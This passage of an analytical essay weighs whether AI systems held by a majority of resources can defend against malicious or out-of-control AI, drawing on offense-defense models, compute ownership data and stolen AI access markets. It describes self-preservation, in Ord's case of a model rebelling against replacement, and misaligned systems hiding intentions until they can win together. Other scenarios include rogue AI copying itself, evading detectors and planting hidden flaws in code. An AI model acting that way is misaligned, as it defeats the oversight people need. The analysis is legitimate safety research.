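The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considered what would happen if anyone could make such an attempt. He imagined that physicists in the 1930s had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Hiding the method would eventually fail because other scientists would work it out. Bostrom expected hundreds of people would then each destroy at least one city, out of hatred, revenge, greed or delusion, or just to see what would happen.

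He called the people and groups who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual". If one person in a million belonged to it, a world of 8 billion people would contain 8,000 such people. If one in eight of them got hold of a suitable weapon, and the authorities had a 99.9% chance of stopping each one, there would again be 1,000 attempts and a 63% chance that at least one succeeded.

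Bostrom hypothesised that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he called its semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting more than a decade.

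A weapon can threaten civilisation without being very easy to make, if a single use is destructive enough. Bostrom compared two projects that would each take five semi-skilled people a year, the first producing one bulky nuclear bomb and the second a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release. He thought most cities would probably survive in the first case, but civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years in the second.

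Bostrom's world is a serious problem for the claim that a resource majority keeps malicious AI in check, because it can already have such a majority. Its states still can't reliably prevent even acts that more than 99% of people strongly oppose, because they can't watch everyone in real time. Bostrom's proposed remedies include highly effective preventive policing, with much more surveillance, and stronger global governance. These remedies are hard to combine with the wide distribution of power that LeCun and Zuckerberg want.

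Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson was sceptical of the related claim that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He had seen no data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs, hacking or the other usual examples. He also warned against basing policy on extreme but very unlikely scenarios. The lack of a past trend is weak evidence about a weapon that nobody has invented yet. But Hanson is right that nobody has measured how many people would use such a weapon, and the 63% above depends entirely on that number.

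### When both sides spend more

In the models so far, only the ratio between the two sides' spending matters. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that the total can matter too. If both sides double their spending, the ratio stays the same, but one side may still gain.

One of their examples is the search for zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the developers and users. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds some of them at random. Defenders fix whatever they find, so an attacker can use only the flaws that defenders missed. The table shows the results of their formula when both sides are equally good at finding flaws and when defenders are ten times better.

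| Flaws the defenders find | Usable flaws if attackers find as many | Usable flaws if attackers find a tenth as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders each find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so better tools on both sides help the attackers at first. Once defenders have found more than half the flaws, further improvements on both sides help the defenders, who miss fewer and fewer of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

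They found the same pattern in a model of an invasion. Suppose an attacking army can cross a border at any of ten points and needs twice the defender's troops at a point to break through there. The defender doesn't know which points the attacker will choose, and each side can make use of at most one unit of troops at each point.

- With one unit each, the defender has 0.1 at every point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8 through.
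- With two units each, the attacker sends one unit to each of two points and gets 1.2 through.
- With five units each, the defender has 0.5 at every point. The attacker can't bring more than one unit to any of them, so nobody gets through.

France left a gap of this kind before the Second World War. Its chain of fortifications, the Maginot Line, didn't cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited this. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if both countries had had twice the resources. For the Normandy landings, the Allies used disinformation to make Germany spread its troops over many possible landing sites. Germany could have defended all of those sites more comfortably if both sides had had much larger forces, but if both forces had been much smaller, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve their aims.

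The pattern holds only if attackers have a limited number of ways in, there is a limit to the resources either side can usefully commit to each, and the defender wins wherever the two sides are evenly matched. Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that missile defence is unlikely to meet their conditions, but that defence against drone swarms might.

The software model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. Developers keep writing new code, so defenders have to find flaws faster than developers create them. The model further assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may often find the same flaws, which helps the defenders because a flaw that both sides find is no longer a zero-day. This supports Zuckerberg's condition that both sides have AI models of a similar generation.

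Defenders also have to invest in security. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, objected that the scaling argument depends on this investment, but many companies with old software and few security staff invest very little. A well-defended software company can then benefit from growing investment while its customers become easier targets.

Some fields may never reach the stage that favours defenders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that near a performance ceiling, where better models barely improve results, a lead in resources may bring little or no advantage. The outcome then depends on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence. In the paper's example, even a very capable model for predicting protein behaviour may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone designed with a somewhat weaker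 model.

### The adversarial discount

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, built a version of the raffle in which attackers adapt to the defences they face. The attacker's AI makes attacks stronger against everyone. It also makes the defender's AI less effective, for instance by learning to evade a detector or by swamping the people who review its alerts. This loss of effectiveness is the adversarial discount. Deploying more defensive AI gives the attacker more to undermine, so it can also increase the attacker's incentive to invest.

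Defenders can use AI to attack their own systems and find weaknesses before attackers do. Bono expects this to reduce the discount but not remove it, because a defender has to fix each weakness without breaking anything else, while an attacker can exploit it immediately.

His arms-race ratio, *R*, compares what a little more AI would do for each side. It is the increase in the chance of a breach from slightly more attacking AI, divided by the decrease from the same amount of extra defensive AI. When *R* is below 1, the extra AI makes more difference for the defender, and when *R* is above 1, it makes more difference for the attacker. Before either side has deployed any AI,

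*R* = *α* / (*δ* × *s*)

Here *α* is how much attacking AI initially strengthens an attack, *δ* is how effective defensive AI is, and *s* is how broad a range of warning signals the defender has. *R* rises as attacking AI becomes more capable and as the defender deploys more AI. It falls with better defensive tools and wider monitoring.

For example, let *α* be 0.5 and *δ* × *s* be 1, so that *R* starts at 0.5. Suppose that the chance of a breach is 20% when neither side has AI, and that attacking AI initially reduces the defender's effectiveness at a rate of 0.5 per unit. If the defender deploys two units of AI and the attacker none, the chance of a breach falls to about 8%. But *R* rises to 2.5, which means the attacker would now gain more from extra AI than the defender would.

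A value above 1 therefore doesn't prove that the defence is failing. *R* also counts units of AI, not money. A defender who can afford far more units than the attacker may be able to tolerate a high *R*. The model therefore doesn't rule out a defence based on superior resources, though it does suggest that each further addition helps less.

Under Bono's conditions, the arms race settles at the same point wherever it starts. A defender who invests late reaches the same point as one who invests early, but suffers more breaches before reaching it.

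### Sharing warnings

Most organisations can be attacked in many places, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. Bono calls these attack surfaces. If a fixed number of security staff have to divide their attention equally among *N* surfaces, the initial *R* becomes

*R* = (*α* × *N*) / (*δ* × *s* × (1 + *γ*(*N* − 1)))

The new term, *γ*, measures how much warnings on one surface help defenders spot attacks on the others. It runs from 0, when they don't help, to 1, when every surface benefits from all the warnings. If *R* is 0.5 with one surface, then with ten surfaces it is 5 when *γ* is 0, about 0.9 when *γ* is 0.5, and 0.5 again when *γ* is 1. In the hospital example, *γ* is 0 when the hospitals have separate defences and 1 when they share one.

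Bono writes that with full sharing, the attacker's advantage from extra surfaces is "completely neutralized". This is true of *R*, but the total risk still grows with the number of surfaces. If each of 100 surfaces independently has a 1% chance of being breached, there is a 63% chance that at least one is breached, even if *R* is the same as for a single surface.

To be fully effective, sharing also has to extend beyond the organisation, because some campaigns can be detected only by comparing attacks on many victims. A company that shares its data bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to others, so Bono expects companies to share too little. He also expects them to spend too much on their own protection, since part of the benefit to them is that the attacker goes after somebody else. A large total defence budget may therefore include a lot of spending that only shifts attacks from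 one victim to another. He argued for this part informally and didn't derive it from a model with many defenders.

Closing one route of attack can even make another more dangerous. An essay from The Course Correct describes an imaginary country that builds impenetrable walls against two neighbours. One of them has biological weapons that it had never dared to use because the disease might spread back across the border, and the walls remove that fear.

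The model has other limits. Shared warnings can't help if an attack leaves traces on only one surface, so attackers with a lot to gain may switch to simpler attacks. They also can't stop the initial compromise when an attacker gets in through a trusted supplier, though they may help defenders notice what the attacker does next. Bono treats *γ* as given and leaves out what it costs to raise. He also didn't estimate *R* for any real organisation, so the model shows what defenders should measure but not which side is ahead.

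### Where a majority of computing power means control

Bitcoin's designer built a system in which a majority of computing power decides the outcome. Bitcoin is a digital currency with a public record of payments and no bank in charge. Computers called miners compete to add blocks of payments to the record by solving puzzles that take a lot of computation. If two versions of the record exist, the miners' software follows the one with more computation behind it.

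To reverse a Bitcoin payment, an attacker has to build a rival version of the record that omits the payment, then overtake the honest miners. In the 2008 paper that introduced Bitcoin, its pseudonymous designer, Satoshi Nakamoto, calculated the attacker's chance of success. If the attacker has a share *q* of the computing power and the honest miners have the rest, *p* = 1 − *q*, the attacker finds the next block with probability *q*.

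Call the attacker's chance of ever making up a gap of one block *r*. With probability *q*, the attacker finds the next block and is level. With probability *p*, the honest miners find it, and the attacker has to make up two blocks one after the other, which has a chance of *r*². So *r* = *q* + *pr*². If the attacker has less than half the power, the solution is *r* = *q*/*p*, and the chance of making up *z* blocks is

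(*q*/*p*)^*z*

For an attacker who is five blocks behind, this gives:

- about 0.002% with 10% of the computing power
- 1.4% with 30%
- 37% with 45%

An attacker with half the power or more is certain to catch up eventually. A shop that waits for five more blocks before handing over the goods faces a higher risk than these figures suggest, because the attacker can work on the rival version in secret during the wait. Nakamoto put that risk at about 0.09% for an attacker with 10% of the power and 18% for one with 30%.

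Even a narrow majority becomes very secure given enough time. An attacker with 45% of the power who is 50 blocks behind has only a 0.004% chance of catching up. Here the attacker's chance of success falls over time, whereas in the case of 1,000 independent attempts it rises.

Several design rules produce this result. All the honest miners' work goes into one record, so an attacker can't pick out a poorly defended part of it. Each new block adds to the work an attacker would have to redo. Honest miners defend the record by mining as usual, so nobody has to notice the attack or get permission to respond. Anyone can check with little computation whether a block follows the rules. An attacker with most of the computing power could reverse its own payments or block other people's, but it couldn't spend their money because it couldn't forge their signatures.

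Hospitals, power grids and cities have no such rules. Computing power that protects one hospital doesn't automatically protect another, and stopping one attack doesn't make the next one harder unless the defenders learn from it. Somebody has to notice suspicious activity, work out whether it is malicious and have the authority to stop it. People also can't undo a death or a pandemic by agreeing on a different version of events.

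Bitcoin's rules give control of the record to whoever has the most computing power, whether or not they are benevolent, so the system is safe only as long as honest participants hold most of that power.

The protection also covers only the record. A thief who steals the secret key that an owner uses to sign payments can take the owner's bitcoins without outcomputing the miners, and the honest majority will record the theft as a valid payment.

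## Arguments about AI systems more capable than people

The raffle and similar models fit cases where human attackers use AI as a tool. Many critics of the claim worry more about a system that plans, hacks and invents better than any person and pursues its own aims. Nobody has built such a system, so arguments about it rely on scenarios of what it and its opponents might do.

One coherent scenario in which the side with more resources loses is enough to refute the claim that it is bound to win, but the scenario doesn't show how likely that loss is. A plan with ten steps that each have an 80% chance of working succeeds only 11% of the time, though a vivid description can make it seem almost certain to work. Still, finding a flaw in one plan doesn't make people safe, since a system more capable than its opponents could choose a plan that none of them had thought of.

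Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, defends this kind of reasoning with an analogy. If astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships approaching Earth, nobody could produce a tested mathematical model of the chance that the aliens would wipe people out, but it would clearly be wrong to call that chance negligible. The analogy is most persuasive to people who already expect very capable AI, because the astronomers in it already know the ships are coming.

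### Why good AI might fail to stop bad AI

Byrnes (2022) argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that good AI, even if powerful, would often fail to stop AI that had escaped human control. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds.) An AI-generated abstract of the essay lists four reasons.

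One argument is that destruction is easier than protection. Byrnes focused on nuclear weapons. An AI trying to destroy its opponents might be able to trick a nuclear state into using its weapons instead of building its own, while a defender would have to keep every nuclear state from being fooled.

People may also not trust the defending AI. To stop a rogue AI quickly, it might need access to other people's computers, power grids or even weapons. If its owners can't prove that it is safe, everyone else has good reason to refuse it that access.

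The good AI may also be short of resources. Byrnes has pointed out elsewhere that an out-of-control AI can steal what it needs, lie to people and cause blackouts or wars, and doesn't need different groups of humans to agree on anything. Having most of the resources makes up for some of this, but only if their owners put enough of them into defence.

The last reason is that defenders may have to prevent malicious AI from being built, not just fight it afterwards. That is a much larger job than protecting their own systems, because they would have to know what everyone with enough chips to build it is doing.

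Byrnes also argues, against LeCun's version of the claim, that there may be no powerful good AI to do the defending. LeCun has proposed a design in which a built-in module scores how bad each situation is, and the AI chooses plans that it expects to keep the score low. Byrnes thinks that in situations unlike those in training, the module may give a low score to something its designers would have hated, or the AI may misjudge what score a plan will get. He expects the result to be a capable AI that doesn't care about people.

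If researchers learn to make AI capable before they learn to make it friendly, and publish what they know, attackers can use that knowledge to build a weapon, but defenders can't use it safely. An optimistic reply is that a kind artificial mind is probably possible, since people are sometimes kind. Byrnes often makes this argument himself but doesn't consider it conclusive, because kindness might depend on growing up with a human body among other humans.

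He thought that better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society were unlikely to be enough. That left three drastic remedies:

- Forcibly prevent anyone from creating AGI, whether good or bad.
- Build a friendly AGI that isn't corrigible, and let it deal with the bad ones.
- After an AGI has caused a catastrophe, build an enormous defence system against all of them.

Byrnes thought it unlikely that anyone would carry out these remedies, because safe and sufficiently powerful AI is hard to build, responsible people would be reluctant to use it aggressively, and small mistakes could be disastrous. The second remedy would remove the handicap that Wei Dai saw in AI that defers to its users, but nobody could do anything if the defender's values turned out to be slightly wrong. The third might be the easiest to win political support for, if enough people survived the catastrophe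 to build it.

These remedies also require much more than a majority of resources. Two of them need an authority that can stop people from building or running AI, and the other needs a machine that answers to nobody. If Byrnes is right, the many competing agents that Zuckerberg hopes for would make the problem worse, since each is another system that could escape. But Byrnes's conclusion depends heavily on how large an advantage attack has over defence, and the abstract gives no estimate of this.

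### A defender that obeys the law

Even if people trust a defensive AI, they may not be allowed to use it. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) point out that an AI that does what its operators want will have to obey the law, because a court can punish those operators. A rogue AI, however, can break into servers to copy itself, or pay people with stolen money. They conclude that LeCun's good AI may not be allowed to stop the bad AI.

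They describe five legal forms that a defensive AI could take, each with its own limits.

| Form | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Fight off attacks on its clients' systems | Has few powers beyond the clients' own servers |
| Police | Pursue an AI that breaks the law | Has to wait for a crime, and to stop at the border |
| Army | Act against foreign opponents | Can't normally act against its own citizens, and may start a war |
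| Security service | Operate in secret at home and abroad | May cause a conflict if anyone finds out |
| Sovereign | Use all the lawful powers of a government | May need a democratic mandate of its own |

But the law also helps defenders a lot. Suppose a rogue AI copies itself onto rented servers in three countries and pays for them from a hacked bank account. The bank can freeze the account, and the hosting companies can disconnect the servers under their own terms of service, without waiting for a court. If a company refuses, police can get a warrant. The rogue AI has to hide from the bank, the hosting companies and the police, all of whom the defenders can openly ask for help. otto.barten and Martin acknowledge some of this, listing money, staff, public credibility and cooperation with the authorities among the defenders' possible advantages.

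The constraint is serious in narrower circumstances. The servers may be in a country that won't cooperate. A warrant may take a day when the AI needs an hour, although governments could authorise some responses in advance. An owner may refuse to shut an AI down because they don't believe it is dangerous or because they want it to take power. If it then gains power by persuading people and buying companies, without breaking any law, the police have no grounds to act until it is too late.

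Governments can loosen the rules for defensive AI, but the paper warns that doing so could endanger citizens. It also suggests that the public would react more strongly to lawbreaking by a more powerful AI. In the extreme case, a defensive AI would have to take over the world to get away with breaking the law even slightly.

Proponents of a "Swiss cheese" defence recommend using several imperfect layers that cover each other's holes. They say it fails if winning in one domain is enough for a takeover. In their example, an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to connect it to a weapon of mass destruction, fires once and threatens to do it again. Strong defences in other domains, such as against hacking or disease, wouldn't help.

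Defenders may get some practice against AI systems that rebel before they are likely to win. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that a model that expects its developers to replace it within months may have to rebel as soon as it has any chance of winning. An AI that will otherwise cease to exist has little to lose from a plan with a 5% chance of success. Most such attempts would fail, and if the first ones are survivable, the failures could persuade legislators to give defenders the powers they lack.

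### Buterin's reply

The most detailed optimistic reply is to *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025. In its worse ending, AI systems automate AI research and become far more capable than people. The leading American and Chinese systems then make a secret deal, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with engineered diseases.

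Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published a response to the AI 2027 scenario on his website in July 2025. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted it for discussion in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin's main objection was that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. He thought this was inconsistent with the rest of the scenario, in which medicine advances so fast that people can cure cancer and even ageing before the end of the decade.

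He considered defenses against the main ways the AI could attack. He proposed cleaning indoor air with filters and ultraviolet light and constantly testing for new viruses, so that an engineered disease could no longer spread quietly through the whole population. He argued that defenders have the long-run advantage in hacking, since they can use AI to find and remove the flaws in their own code. He also suggested that people could have their own AI assistants, running on hardware they control, to warn them when someone is trying to mislead them.

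Buterin accepted that many of these measures look unrealistic on a short timescale today, but argued that they would be more feasible in the world *AI 2027* describes. If the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories and solar panels by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters by then. He still favoured slower AI development, but he opposed the idea that safety requires one country or company to get far ahead of everyone else, because his defences depend on many people having good technology.

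One commenter objected that in *AI 2027* the defensive technology would come from AI, and the best AI systems are all on the same side. Those systems could fail to invent filters or virus tests that stood in the way of their plan, or supply versions that don't work. Buterin's reply therefore works only if there are several independent AI developers, which isn't the case in the scenario.

The objection is weaker for some defences than for others. Anyone can measure whether a filter removes particles from the air, and the filter keeps working regardless of the goals of the AI that designed it. Checking a million lines of security software for a deliberate flaw is much harder. Buterin argues persuasively that the scenario leaves out an important part of the contest. However, a better filter would protect only the buildings that install it, and enough owners might not do so in time.

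Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, objected more broadly that arguments like Buterin's apply to AI of roughly human ability but not to AI that invents and plans at a truly superhuman level. He thought the defences would therefore provide only months or years of safety, but that they might be crucial for getting through that period.

### Absolute and relative power

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), by the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak, argues that people could survive a hostile superintelligence because the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to others. With its present weapons, including an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, North Korea might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated.

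Barak divides the world's compute into what attackers use, what defenders use and what everyone else uses for profit. If defenders have ten times as much as attackers and AI makes both sides' compute 100 times as useful, the ratio is still 10 to 1. If AI makes the attackers' compute 300 times as useful and the defenders' only 100 times, the ratio falls to about 3 to 1. Barak accepts that the safe ratio could change in this way, but expects the change to be limited. He also thinks very large attacks become disproportionately hard, as killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is harder than killing the same number in many small ones.

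North Korea is an awkward example, though. Nobody has disarmed it, and it stays within limits largely because its leaders want to survive. That kind of deterrence doesn't work against the reckless or suicidal attackers for whom the strategy-stealing assumption fails.

Barak also rejects Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. He argues that as long as aligned AI dominates, it will discover dangerous technologies first and give people time to prepare. He adds that the COVID-19 pandemic showed how fast governments can impose harsh restrictions. Such dominance makes an early warning likely, but not certain every time. If aligned systems do 99% of the research and each discovery is equally likely to come from any unit of it, they have a 99% chance of making any given discovery first. With 20 dangerous discoveries, hostile systems still have an 18% chance of making at least one first.

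He proposes reserving a fixed and sufficiently high share of compute for safety research and monitoring, so that the majority doesn't spend nearly everything on other things. He also proposes relying more on detecting malicious users than on having models refuse their requests, because an attacker has to get past refusals only once but has to escape detection every time. If each of 500 questions to an AI carries a 1% chance of detection, the attacker has a more than 99% chance of getting caught.

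Detection works only where someone can monitor the model, so it can't cover open-weight models that attackers run on their own machines. The essay Meta published also promises personal agents with a private mode that even Meta can't see into. This mode protects people from surveillance by companies and governments, which Barak also worries about, but it prevents the kind of monitoring his argument depends on.

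### When a system improves itself

Near the end of the essay, Zuckerberg raised perhaps the most serious problem for his own argument. An AI that works on its own efficiency could in theory get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, from each gigawatt of electricity. It could then outmatch everyone else combined while using only a fraction of the world's compute.

The relevant quantity is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Suppose the self-improving AI has 1 unit of compute and everyone else has 99. After a 100-fold gain, it has 100 units of effective compute against 99. More generally, if everyone else's software stays the same, an AI with an efficiency gain of *g* draws level when its share of the world's compute is

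1 / (1 + *g*)

If defenders also have to spend *k* times what the attacker spends (*D* ≥ *k* × *A*), the defence starts to fail at a share of 1 / (1 + *kg*).

| Efficiency gain | Share that matches everyone else | Share at which defence fails if *k* is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.1% | 0.99% |
| 100 times | 0.99% | 0.10% |
| 1,000 times | 0.10% | 0.01% |

Zuckerberg offered the 100-fold gain as an illustration, not a forecast, and later measurements of software progress give a better idea of what is plausible. The gain could also mean 100 times as many copies of a system rather than one system that is 100 times cleverer. Extra copies can't make a virus grow faster in a laboratory or build a factory overnight. Much of what defenders do has the same limits, but the gain could still be decisive in contests that take place mainly on computers.

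Zuckerberg considered whether several laboratories might develop self-improving AI at about the same time and let their systems check one another, but he saw no good reason to expect those systems to be benevolent. He argued instead that people must direct "the significant majority of intelligence". Companies would build enough compute to stay competitive in self-improvement while committing most of it to people's own goals.

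But having most of the compute doesn't necessarily mean having most of the intelligence. Suppose companies give 20 of 100 units of compute to self-improving AI and 80 to people's agents. If only the self-improving AI gets the 100-fold gain, it has 2,000 units of effective compute, and people direct less than 4% of the total. If everyone gets the gain, people direct 8,000 units, which is still 80% of the total.

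Whether the remedy works therefore depends on how quickly improvements spread. With this split, people keep a majority only if their agents' software is more than a quarter as efficient as the self-improving AI's. If efficiency doubles every month, people lose their majority once they fall two months behind. Zuckerberg himself writes that AI companies copy one another's innovations within months, and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". A laboratory would have a strong commercial reason to protect such a lead, and a misaligned AI would have its own reason to keep its discoveries secret.

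Even software that does spread may not be safe. If the self-improving AI writes the programs that run on the other 80 units, it may be able to hide something in them, and people would then only appear to control those units.

Competition also makes the 80–20 split hard to maintain. Zuckerberg says any laboratory that doesn't give a substantial amount of compute to self-improvement will fall behind. The same pressure would tempt a laboratory that gives 20% to give 30%, and he doesn't explain who would stop it. He sensibly wants laboratories to watch the AI's goals carefully and to coordinate if they see signs of harm, but they would need to notice those signs before the balance had shifted.

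Some of the difficulty comes from his claim that an AI improving itself is "by definition" pursuing its own goals. It could instead be pursuing goals that people gave it. For example, engineers can tell an AI to halve the cost of running a model, and then test the result and decide whether to use it. Compute used this way is still under human direction, at least while people can understand the tests.

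Herd's concern is about growth rather than efficiency. Responsible people with powerful AI may be reluctant to turn whole landscapes into factories, while the worst actor may do it straight away. Suppose the worst actor starts with 1 unit of resources and doubles them every month, while the others start with 99 and double theirs every two months. The worst actor catches up after about 13 months. The others start with time to respond, but they lose their majority unless they use that time to interfere or to grow as fast.

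A reader replied that Herd's scenario was inconsistent, because if striking first is enough to win, the first responsible group to build such an AI could use it to prevent anyone else from building one. Herd thought this might be possible but bloody, and that the people in charge might not be willing to try.

### Whether the systems would fail together

Everything so far assumes that some AI systems are good and others are bad. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that such a mixture is unlikely. He expected the first very advanced AI systems to be so similar that all would be aligned to about the same degree.

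His reasons were mostly economic. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so a developer that has trained one can run many copies, and most organisations will buy access instead of training their own. A rival that trains its own will probably copy a method that has already worked, because a failed attempt is expensive. Developers will use the first systems to help build the next ones, which will inherit their virtues and faults.

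If he is right, counting systems is a poor way to judge safety. Suppose each of five laboratories has a 5% chance of producing misaligned AI. If their failures are independent, the chance that three or more fail is about 0.1%. If they all use the same flawed method, the chance that all five fail is 5%. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but in the second, a failure at one laboratory means the others have failed too, so they can't rely on one another.

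Hubinger also thought that similar systems would find it easy to cooperate. Misaligned systems could all behave well until they had a good chance of winning and then turn on people together, so people might never get the early warnings that Ord's reasoning implies.

His argument has a hopeful side. He expected less careful groups to build advanced AI eventually, but only after the leaders were well ahead, so the latecomers' systems would be comparatively weak. If the leaders' systems are aligned, their lead would be close to the resource majority that LeCun and Zuckerberg describe.

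One critic accepted that laboratories would use similar algorithms but expected them to train their models further on very different data for different jobs. The critic thought this later training would strongly affect alignment. Hubinger answered that once a system is general enough, further training mostly changes which task it does, without changing its underlying aims. The critic also asked why misaligned systems would share the same goals, and noted that people are built very much alike and still fail to cooperate. Another commenter expected more variety as long as nobody knows how to align AI, because developers would keep trying new methods until one worked.

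Rival laboratories are the main source of variety among models in practice. But models with different values, as Zuckerberg wants, could still share a weakness, so the later evidence on correlated failure is relevant here. Zuckerberg also defends distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Distillation spreads power by helping smaller developers catch up, but it may also pass one model's faults on to competing models.

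Hubinger's argument is much less reassuring about misuse. Someone with an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing harmful requests, and even if every system were equally well aligned with its user, some would still be helping criminals.

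## Measurements of computing power: who holds it and what it buys

A few large companies do hold most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips and money behind AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Goodman cited a similar figure for only four of these companies, leaving out Meta.

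Epoch AI estimates that Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and Epoch AI converts other chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their top speeds at one kind of arithmetic. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI puts the number in operation at about 16 million, assuming that new chips take three months to start running.

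These figures are rough. Epoch AI estimates who owns Nvidia's chips from the company's disclosures, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending, and its data miss some owners. Epoch AI's newsletter put the five companies' share at about two-thirds instead of 71%, but either figure leaves little doubt about who the largest owners are.

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues collected data on 500 AI supercomputers and found that about 75% of the total performance was in the United States and 15% in China. Their data covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, so the true split could be quite different. They also found that companies' share of the performance grew from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell. Using this computing power to defend against malicious AI would therefore be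 mainly up to companies.

The size of the majority depends on the opponent. The terrorists LeCun imagined would need 2,000 graphics processors. If each were an H100, the terrorists would have one eight-thousandth of the chips in operation. An advantage of 8,000 to 1 is enough for most values of *k* in the earlier examples, though not for the 9,900 in the raffle example with 100 separately defended hospitals. The United States would have an advantage of only 5 to 1 over a hostile government with 15% of the world's compute.

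### Using other people's chips

Malicious users don't need to own many chips, because they can use someone else's. Even leading AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also notes that Google's chips serve outside customers as well as its own AI laboratory and the rest of the company. A chip that a criminal rents from Google would still count towards the 71% held by supposedly benevolent companies, so the figure shows who could switch the machines off, but not who is using them or for what.

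For a short job, renting chips is much cheaper than buying them. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 2,000 chips for a week costs $672,000, whereas buying them would cost tens of millions of dollars. A rental of that size might attract attention, and the cloud provider can ask who is paying. But an attacker who only wants to run a model that is already trained needs far fewer chips, and a small open-weight model fits on a single gaming graphics card.

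Attackers can also open an account with a commercial AI service and try to talk the model into helping. This gives them access to some of the best models available, but the company can see what they are doing. Anthropic has assigned risk scores from 0 to 100 to people who misused its models, based on who they seemed to be, how much the model contributed and how much harm was or could have been done. Such scores cover only misuse the company notices.

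Much of the AI that criminals buy is worse than what anyone can get legally. ThreatDown (2026), a security vendor, found that most "criminal AI" is an ordinary model with a trick for getting past its safeguards, resold access to a commercial service, or a fake. Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) described a study of the WormGPT service by the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University. The service ran Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. The advertised viruses, which were supposed to rewrite themselves to avoid detection, didn't exist.

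About 200 of the service's more than 4,000 registered accounts had paid. According to Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700*, the service mostly retold publicly available articles on cybersecurity. This is only limited evidence that malicious users will stay behind, because the customers for such services are mainly beginners and skilled attackers have better options.

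### What stolen access costs

One of these options is to steal access to a strong model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes criminals who break into companies' cloud accounts and run AI models at the companies' expense. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that the bills exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and reached $1 million in total before the victims cut off access. Some victims hadn't been using AI services in the hacked accounts, so the intruders switched them on.

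Some criminals specialize in breaking in, while others run what Google calls LLM Mixers, which pool stolen access and resell it. One such service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models. A comparable legal subscription costs $100 to $250, and Google thinks Jet Night can make a profit only by using stolen keys. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, or about $2 per call.

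Two weeks later, Google Threat Intelligence Group published further findings in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Mixers charge between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). (A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes.) The range is presumably wide because better models cost more. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* reports that Google found the adverts on Russian- and Chinese-language marketplaces.

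The identity-security company Okta found even larger discounts, with some offers 70% to 90% below standard subscription prices (*Inside the underground market for AI access*). But according to SecurityBrief US, Google reported earlier in 2026 that average underground prices for AI-related accounts had more than doubled that year, which may mean that supply isn't keeping up with demand. Stolen access is also unreliable. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims found the break-ins and cancelled their keys.

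None of this significantly reduces the majority's total computing power. At $2 an hour, the whole $1 million would have paid for 500,000 hours on one H100, and the 16 million chips in operation do that much work in about two minutes. But a criminal group that could never have afforded a $1 million bill can now run one up in a day, and the people it attacks may be paying it.

Attackers can also combine these sources. Help Net Security reported that Google found an automated hacking program on one criminal server that was connected to several leading commercial models and to models running locally. If a company blocks one account, such a program may be able to switch to another model.

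### How far behind open-weight models are

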